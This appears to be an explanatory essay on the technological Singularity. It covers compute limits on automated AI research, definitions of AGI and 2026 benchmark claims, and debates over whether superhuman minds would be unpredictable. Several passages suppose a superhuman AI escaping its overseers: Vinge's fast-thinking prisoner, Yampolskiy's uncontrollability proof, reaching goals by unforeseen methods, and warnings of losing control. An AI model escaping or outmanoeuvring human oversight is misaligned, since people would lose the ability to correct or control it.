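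Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) presents evidence for the bottleneck. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, or work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts.

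Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider the extreme case, in which computing power is the only input to research on algorithms. The length of task that AI can complete then grows in proportion to computing power, so if computing grows half as fast, so does AI's progress on this measure. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2033, four years later than if computing power kept growing at its past rate. They acknowledge that their assumption rules out an explosion, so the forecast is not evidence against one.

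Even without a hard limit, fixed computing power lowers r. If labour supplies only a third of the effective research input and computing power supplies the rest, doubling the labour counts as only a third of a doubling of that input. Estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would fade.

Training time is a related constraint, because a leading model takes about three months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, and it barely changed the results.

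More analysis of past data is unlikely to settle the matter, because computing power, researchers and algorithms all improved together. Experiments could separate their effects. For example, a company could randomly assign different computing budgets to similar teams and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. It could also test whether methods discovered on small models still work on large ones, though this may require very large training runs, which few organisations can afford. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

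### Three feedback loops

If software progress faded for lack of computing power, AI could still help provide more computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops. They estimate the room for improvement in terms of effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
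|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Mining, and building and running factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10^5 times on Earth |

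The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, far above the threshold of one. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so growth would be exponential even without better designs, unless materials ran short. Davidson and colleagues give about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and about 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

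The three loops could play out in several different ways. Software might improve a thousandfold within months and then stall until new chips arrive. Or software progress might never become explosive by itself, and progress would accelerate only as robots built more chip factories, slowly at first but eventually very fast. Davidson and colleagues think AI is now very unlikely to leap from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, a scenario Bostrom discussed in 2014, because new models take too long to train and computing power is limited.

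### One project or the whole economy?

Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from a global one that spreads across the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated which was more likely on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI that could improve its own design might overtake the rest of the world, because each gain would immediately make it better at finding the next. He pointed out that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had given humans an enormous advantage. Hanson replied that ability comes from many separate innovations, which firms buy, copy and adapt from one another. He expected no single project to outpace everyone else's combined efforts.

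Hanson did expect the economy as a whole to grow extremely fast. In a 1998 model that Sandberg describes, machines at first make human workers more productive, then replace them as the price of machine intelligence falls. The economy then doubles in months rather than years, because people can manufacture machine workers as needed instead of waiting for human workers to grow up. The model does not assume that research speeds up, so rapid growth across the economy requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a dominant project.

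The growth equation shows when a small lead would matter. If two projects follow the same curve from the first table, one a year behind the other, and share nothing, exponential growth keeps the leader about 11% ahead. With φ = 0.5, the lead shrinks to 5% by year 19. With φ = 1.5, the leader is at 4 and the follower at 3.3 in year 10, but by year 19 they are at 400 and 100. Accelerating growth therefore supports Yudkowsky's view if the follower cannot copy the leader's discoveries. If discoveries leak within weeks, as Hanson's argument suggests many would, the gap stays much smaller.

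How widely power would spread also depends on which feedback loop is strongest. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, because whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms would need little else. Progress in chip technology would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that also needed new mines, factories and power plants would probably involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states. A project that ran short of computing power would have to buy chips from the rest of the economy, which is much closer to what Hanson expected.

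## What is AGI, and what part does it play in the Singularity?

Growth models of an intelligence explosion start from AI that can do the work of human researchers. Many writers call such AI "AGI", but others expect AGI long before or long after that point, and a few leave AGI out of their accounts. They disagree partly about how AI will develop and partly about what "AGI" means, since the term has had several incompatible definitions since 1997.

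### From a military article to company charters

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, was the first to use the term AGI, in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, object that this definition covers both what a machine does and how it works. Today's language models do not learn the way people do, and an AI could serve in every operation Gubrud had in mind without resembling a brain.

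According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. Legg suggested it to his former employer Ben Goertzel, who needed a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the suggestion but came to prefer it to the alternatives, and that he heard about Gubrud only a few years later. The name suited a small group of researchers who wanted to build general thinking machines when most of the field had given up on that goal. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people in the 1990s thought you were "a nutcase" if you even talked about it.

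The book, published in 2007, described AGI as systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree, solve varied problems, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This definition does not compare AGI with people, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But computer scientists came to use a definition based on human abilities, and Legg and Goertzel both came to describe AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

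AI companies then made AGI their goal and changed the comparison again. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also cites Google, which defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft, which describes a common view of it as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. An AI that matched people at every desk job but outperformed them at none would meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

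The word "AGI" also had legal force for a time, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on it. The two companies reportedly took it to mean AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. By September 2026, the agreement no longer depended on AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his remark and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

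### Work, levels and abilities

An economic definition is convenient because people already put prices on work. Morris and colleagues see two problems with it. First, some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value. Second, an AI produces economic value only when people use it, and laws or customs may prevent that for years after the AI is good enough. They recommend judging a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Profit is an even worse guide. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

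Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with a scale. They separate performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do), so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
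| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this level is superintelligence) |

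A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think that most earlier definitions of AGI correspond to level 2 and that the definition in OpenAI's charter corresponds to level 4. They treat autonomy separately because the owner of a very capable system can still choose to use it only as an adviser. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition.

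The scale does not specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people also perform better on some tasks than on others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests, so any revision is discretionary.

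Hendrycks and colleagues supply the missing list of tasks. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skills. They take the skills from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and score AI systems on ten broad abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for vision, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

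A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 around 2028, but one through the two memory scores stays at zero. The total can also mislead because a system with full marks for everything except memory would score 90 and still forget each day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which conflicts with adding up the scores. If the lowest of the ten scores were used instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

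Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, do not use a total score. They too list ten faculties, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would report the percentage of people a system outperforms in each faculty.

This requires deciding which people to test, and publications from the same company differ on the choice. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median human. The median human scores close to zero on a task such as translating Japanese into English, so a mediocre translation program would pass their test but fail that of Morris and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless equate their threshold with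 Morris and colleagues' level 2.

### One system, several verdicts

Claims about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, show how much depends on the definition of AGI. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", and three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same complaint within hours, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

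The best evidence that Astra is general comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model generally acts about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out how an environment behaves. ARC Prize also warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

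The two scores belong to the same model, so testers have to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a product as people use it, with its built-in tools, which favours the higher score. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such aids. They call strengths that hide a weakness "capability contortions", as when a model rereads a very long transcript because it cannot form lasting memories.

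AI agents do much worse on a test of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

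| Definition of AGI | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Generality, even at a low level of skill | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, and so were the chatbots of 2023 |
| Ability to learn unfamiliar tasks | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Probably, if short games are a fair test |
| Level 2 on the Google DeepMind scale | 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6% on using computer programs (OSWorld 2.0) | Arguable, because the scale has no agreed list of tasks |
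| A well-educated adult's ten abilities | No published score; GPT-5 had 57 out of 100 | Unknown |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | About 21% of projects on the Remote Labor Index | No |

The verdict in the last row may change. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. It is now above 40%, so it cannot rise that much again, but a small further gain would take it past half. Even then, the charter's condition would not clearly be met. The charter requires AI to outperform humans, while the index only requires it to match a professional. The index also leaves out nursing, building and all other physical work, and it is weak evidence about jobs in which people spend years learning how one organisation works.

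Experts gave equally varied answers that autumn. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, a position he and Peter Norvig had taken in 2023. They argue that predicting the next word of any text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that does it well can do many other things too. After using Astra, Goertzel found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly general system would learn from far less data. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was still two to three years away. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

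Critics of the companies also shift their standard for AGI. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in his reply to Huang he cited a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which a general system should complete at least eight of ten tasks. Forrester objects that several of those tasks look more like superintelligence. The standard also shifts in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), where one of the sample definitions requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which Morris and colleagues would call level 5.

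How much of the argument for the Singularity remains to be made once AGI arrives depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means a machine that is better than everyone at everything, it is superintelligent by definition. But if the definition is loose enough that ChatGPT was AGI in 2023, the arrival of AGI is almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Where each author puts AGI

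The main accounts of the Singularity start from quite different machines.

| Author | Where the account starts | Part played by AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | None: the argument begins above the human level |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence, in machines or in people | One possible route, with superhuman machines following soon after |
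| Yudkowsky (2001) | A program that can improve its own design | A level the program may pass on the way |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Steady exponential growth in computing | A milestone in 2029, sixteen years before the Singularity |
| Chalmers (2010) | A machine at least as intelligent as an average person | The first premise |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | AI that can do all the research at an AI company | Replaced by a different threshold |

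Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, which would be level 5 on the Google DeepMind scale, so it does not explain how to get there from a human-level machine. Vinge expected that step to be short, and Genewein and colleagues list advantages of software that support his view. Programs can run fast and in large numbers, and copies keep everything the original has learned and can share what each learns afterwards.

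Genewein and colleagues also doubt that a machine merely equal to a person will ever exist. Today's models already surpass people at many tasks while lacking the generality of AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. The remaining distance to superintelligence could still be large, depending on how one defines superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. They see four ways to get there from AGI: larger systems, new methods, large groups of cooperating AIs, and self-improvement.

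In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell its conversation from a person's, and the Singularity to follow sixteen years later, in 2045. He based the later date on computing power. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, and expected the computing power that people add each year to reach that figure in the early 2030s. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A year's spending would then buy 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

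So for Kurzweil, machine intelligence accumulates from 2029 to 2045 while people gradually merge with their machines. His dates do not depend on a sudden burst of self-improvement, and AGI is a point on the curve that triggers nothing by itself. His choice of a billionfold increase is somewhat arbitrary. It requires about thirty doublings, or roughly one every six months between the early 2030s and 2045. If he had thought a millionfold increase was enough, the same curve would have put the Singularity around 2040.

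Chalmers needs human-level AI for his argument to begin, but he allows decades for the next step, so Kurzweil's sixteen years would fit comfortably.

Among the accounts that begin with a machine, Yudkowsky's early writing gives human-level intelligence the smallest role. In 2001 he described a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. He thought it would need some kind of general intelligence, but it would not have to think like a person or match one in every ability. It could be very good at programming and very poor at conversation when its improvements began to build on one another. By the time it could pass for human, it might already be far ahead of people in every ability that mattered for the intelligence explosion.

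### Automated AI research as the threshold

Recent work keeps Yudkowsky's emphasis on one crucial ability but doesn't require a single program to have it. Eth and Davidson focus on whether AI systems, however many there are, can do the research that a company's staff now do. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and so create markedly more advanced systems. They list it separately from AGI because either could come first.

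An AI could be capable of AI research without being AGI, or the reverse. The test for AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues propose includes keeping a musical beat, recognising voices and reacting quickly to a signal. An AI that failed all of these could still write code, design experiments and interpret the results. On the other hand, most well-educated adults could not do research at a leading AI company. A machine that only just matched such an adult would count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but might be no use as a researcher.

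The research threshold also has the advantage of including a mechanism. Automated research feeds directly into the next generation of AI, so the models in the previous section can at least be used to identify what evidence would show progress speeding up. AGI is defined by comparison with people, and whether anything follows from it depends on what the machine can do.

The automation of AI research is also hard to date. Genewein and colleagues expect it to affect progress most once it is complete, but they think it plausible that AI already helps by producing better training data for later models. Years of partial automation separate that kind of help from full automation, with people doing a shrinking share of the work. Most of this happens inside companies that publish little about it. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model, but they have to rely on a company's word for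 how much of its research AI does.

### Is there a moment of AGI?

AI abilities have developed unevenly, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". Some conclude that it makes no sense to ask when AGI will arrive, because a model may program like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning, and there is no agreed way to combine the two abilities into one measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that the question still makes sense if AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert. Under that definition, AI that falls short of experts at some tasks is not yet AGI.

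That reply is correct. A definition that requires every ability does give a single moment, but that moment depends entirely on the slowest ability and may come long after most of the consequences. Suppose there were ten abilities, and AI reached the human level in one of them every year from 2021 to 2030. Under a definition that requires most of them, AGI arrives with the sixth ability, in 2026. Under a definition that requires all of them, it arrives in 2030, by which time AI has had nine years to move beyond people in the first. If the last ability took until 2040 instead, only the second date would change, moving back ten years to 2040.

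Some of those consequences do not require AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, even if models became no more capable. They therefore suggest that a series of large changes may be more realistic than a single step caused by the arrival of AGI. Sam Altman similarly said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

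*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes dropping the comparison with humans. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities favoured by evolution, so the most capable machines need not have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that no person can do. This measure would be closer to the meaning of AGI in Goertzel's 2007 book. It avoids the arbitrary human level, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and disagreement over that choice is much of why AGI is hard to define.

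The human threshold is still worth keeping. As long as AI lacks even one ability that a job requires, a person has to supply it and becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. In a research laboratory, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 95% to 100% could therefore matter more than raising it from 50% to 95%. A threshold based on all tasks marks the point where this bottleneck disappears, at least for mental work. Morris and colleagues also suggest that reaching even level 2 may bring rapid social change. Finally, forecasters and governments need an event on which to base predictions and rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that they say exactly which event they mean and track several abilities alongside it.

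At present nobody could confirm that an AI system had matched people in every cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues find that the available tests cover learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition poorly. Many of the good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

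## Would superhuman intelligence make the future unpredictable?

Vinge also treated human-level intelligence as a limit on forecasting. People can often predict what other people will do because their minds are alike, and he doubted that they could do the same for minds more intelligent than their own. He mixed this claim with several others, but its truth doesn't depend on whether machines set off an intelligence explosion.

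### Vinge's argument

Almost any long-range forecast contains a model of human behaviour. An estimate of oil demand in 2050, for example, assumes that people will invent, trade, vote and fight for roughly the reasons they do now. Even a crude model can work as long as people make the important decisions, but it would describe the wrong actors if more intelligent minds made them. A better model would be hard to build, because the forecaster would have to work out what a more intelligent mind would think of. Vinge gave this reason in a 2001 interview quoted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, saying that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would not come from us.

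Vinge first ran into the problem as a novelist. When he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, reprints Vinge's account. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his NASA essay, Vinge (1993) reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, were having the same trouble. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" that their extrapolations could not get past.

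Novelists' trouble writing about superhuman minds is fairly weak evidence about forecasting in general. A novelist has to know what the characters want and say, and a superhuman mind would make such details the hardest to supply. Other forecasts can be useful with less detail, since a government, for example, may only need to know whether there will be a war.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind run faster. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every 32 seconds of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which he found hard to describe. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life,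 would produce any human insight.

Only a strongly superhuman mind would be beyond human understanding. A person could in principle follow everything that a sped-up human mind had thought, though if that mind ran a million times faster, retracing a single day of its thought would take more than 2,700 years. Extra time might be no help in understanding a strongly superhuman mind.

Fast minds may also think faster than they can change the world. In the comments Hanson collected in 1998, Max More, co-founder of *Extropy*, pointed out that such minds would still need the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

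Vinge thought that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity. He expected superhuman minds to exchange information at widely varying speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. They might also copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate self would lose much of its meaning. These guesses are vague, but they are still predictions, so Vinge did not believe the future was wholly unknowable.

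### Would you have to play as well as the machine?

Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools, from the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. You would have to play at Deep Blue's level to predict its every move, because anyone who could predict the moves could also play them.

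*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) generalised this into an impossibility result that holds even if people know the machine's ultimate goals. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

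The proof rules out only predicting every decision unaided. It doesn't rule out predicting some of them, and guessing that Deep Blue will capture an undefended queen takes little skill. Someone with a second copy of the program could also use it to find the next move without understanding chess. *On Controllability of AI* itself acknowledges that statistical predictions could be better than random.

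Someone may be able to predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a weak player, unable to tell which is best, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the player can still predict that Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it has an advantage the player missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

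The result of a game becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill widens. Doubling an Elo lead from 400 points to 800 raises the stronger player's odds from about ten to one to about a hundred to one. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives you to the airport across an unfamiliar city, you can't predict which way the car will turn at the next junction, but you can be confident that it will end up at the airport.

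Both examples depend on knowing the goal. Everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, and the passenger knows where the friend is going. If nobody knows a superhuman machine's goal, predicting that it will succeed rules out very few outcomes. *Vingean uncertainty* gives a partial answer, using the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could infer that the machine was moving electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. Nearly any large project needs energy and materials, so we could expect a superhuman machine to acquire them without knowing its final purpose.

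Unlike the real world, chess also limits players to a known set of moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that it won't tip the board over. A superhuman machine acting in the real world might achieve a familiar goal by a method that nobody had thought possible. Knowing that the machine will win is not much help to the weaker side in preparing for the method it will use.

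### What would still hold?

Several commentators in Hanson's collection thought that Vinge had given up on prediction too early. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction only requires judging some futures more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, for example, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than his rivals. Nielsen argued that people could still rule out some possibilities even after superhuman machines had taken over. Signals would not travel faster than light, and no machine could copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists discovered the second limit only in 1982, although it follows from principles known since the 1920s, and Nielsen expected people to find more such limits.

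This argument depends on limits that people have proved or tested very thoroughly, because a more intelligent mind might well manage a task that no human has managed. Physical limits also leave an enormous range of possibilities open, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about the political and economic institutions of a world with superhuman intelligence.

Resource needs narrow the range further. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that anyone who passed through a Singularity would still have to deal with the rest of humanity to get physical necessities and protection. Vinge replied that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. That seems a fair answer to the claim that they would depend on people, but they would still need energy and materials.

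Bostrom suggested that competition would make superhuman agents more predictable. If many independent agents competed, economic reasoning should explain some of their behaviour, as it does for firms whose managers an economist has never met. But he suspected that there might be only one such agent. In that case he would look to its values, which its creators would have chosen unless they made a serious mistake. Someone who knew those values could predict the general direction of events, but perhaps not the details, since it might be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value.

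### Are people like goldfish?

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson's main criticism was that the comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand another that is far enough above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can use language, logic and several sciences of the mind to describe minds very different from their own. Groups of people also understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, without a sharp cutoff. He complained that many intelligent people stopped thinking when they reached the word "unknowable", and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

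Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply and retreated to his milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature whose conscious, decision-making part was not much deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because of vast unconscious processing. A person might understand such a creature fairly well. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a post from the email debate that followed, Hanson found little to object to in the milder claim and turned to timing, which he now considered the central issue.

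Hanson's criticism is more effective against the claim that the future would be incomprehensible than against the claim that it would be unpredictable. Nielsen noted that understanding something doesn't make it predictable. People understand quite well how elections work but can't say who will govern a country in twenty years.

Useful prediction may also require very little understanding. Hal Finney, another participant in the email debate, observed that a butterfly knows nothing of human thought but avoids large animals, which is usually the right response to people. Humans might predict superhumans at a similarly basic level. But a butterfly cannot anticipate insecticide, which could matter more to it than everything its instincts cover.

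### Three claims about unpredictability

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one.

| Claim | What people could still know | What it means for planning |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed prediction: people can't foresee the particular actions of superhuman minds | Likely outcomes, physical limits and rough probabilities | Prefer measures that work against many possible actions, and settle the machines' goals beforehand |
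| No prediction at all: people can know nothing about what follows | Nothing | No plan for that period is better than any other |
| Change too fast to follow: events outrun people's ability to react | Possibly a great deal | Decide in advance, automate the response or slow the change down |

The chess example and Yampolskiy's proof support only the claim that detailed prediction is impossible. People already plan without detailed predictions. A bank can keep less cash in its branches without knowing how a robbery will unfold. Planning this way is harder with superhuman machines, because the range of possible actions is wider, but it isn't hopeless.

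Vinge sometimes made the much stronger claim that no prediction is possible. Elon University records him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Bostrom objected that, if this were so, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well. No one could predict whether building a superhuman machine carefully would turn out better than building it carelessly. Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself; in reply to Hanson, he called speculation about superhumans "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow.

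Change can be predictable and still too fast to keep up with. Suppose a company releases a new generation of machines every six months, on a schedule published in advance, and parliament takes two years to pass a law. Each law then comes into force four generations late, even though nobody was surprised. But a superhuman mind that acted only once every ten years might baffle everyone and still leave them enough time to respond.

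AI executives mostly emphasised speed in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, published a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon", which was meant to tell economists and policymakers to expect "significant, rapid change". His company, Anthropic, had warned the month before that AI was improving so quickly that people might lose control of it, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause development.

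The claim that change could become too fast to follow is weaker than Vinge's, because it doesn't require any mind that people are unable to understand. Large numbers of human-level machines could produce such change, and so could Vinge's weak superhumanity. A pause would help people catch up with fast change, but time alone would do little to help them understand strong superhumanity, just as it wouldn't help a dog understand its owner.

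Altman came closer to Vinge in a podcast that December. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he found it hard to have strong intuitions about models much smarter than people, though he was willing to predict nanobots and a space elevator. He thought governments would have to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also wanted limits on "how fast and how far" recursive self-improvement may go. A limit on speed would give people time to react, but only a limit on how far it may go would address Vinge's argument, which concerns the gap in intelligence.

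## What do transhumanists add to the picture?

Altman would keep the gap in intelligence between machines and people small by limiting the machines. Transhumanists would rather close it by making people more intelligent. In their writing, the Singularity became a forecast about people as well as machines. Humans would stop ageing, think faster and eventually become "posthuman", too different from us to still be called human.

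In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More distinguished a Singularity in which runaway AI leaves humans behind from a "surge", in which people become posthuman in stages and at different times. He thought the surge more likely, probably around the middle of this century, and expected human lifespans to increase greatly before people became superintelligent. Kurzweil added that a surge need not make the future incomprehensible. If people improve along with their technology, some of them will always be able to follow what is happening, though people with ordinary brains might not.

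### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil places the merger of people and machines within a history of the universe. The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available from The Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005), divides that history into six epochs according to what carries information in each.

| Epoch | What carries the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
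| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve activity |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains combined with machines |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe, reorganised for computing |

Each epoch produces the next. Evolution working on DNA produced brains, and brains produced technology. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch and spreads beyond Earth in the sixth.

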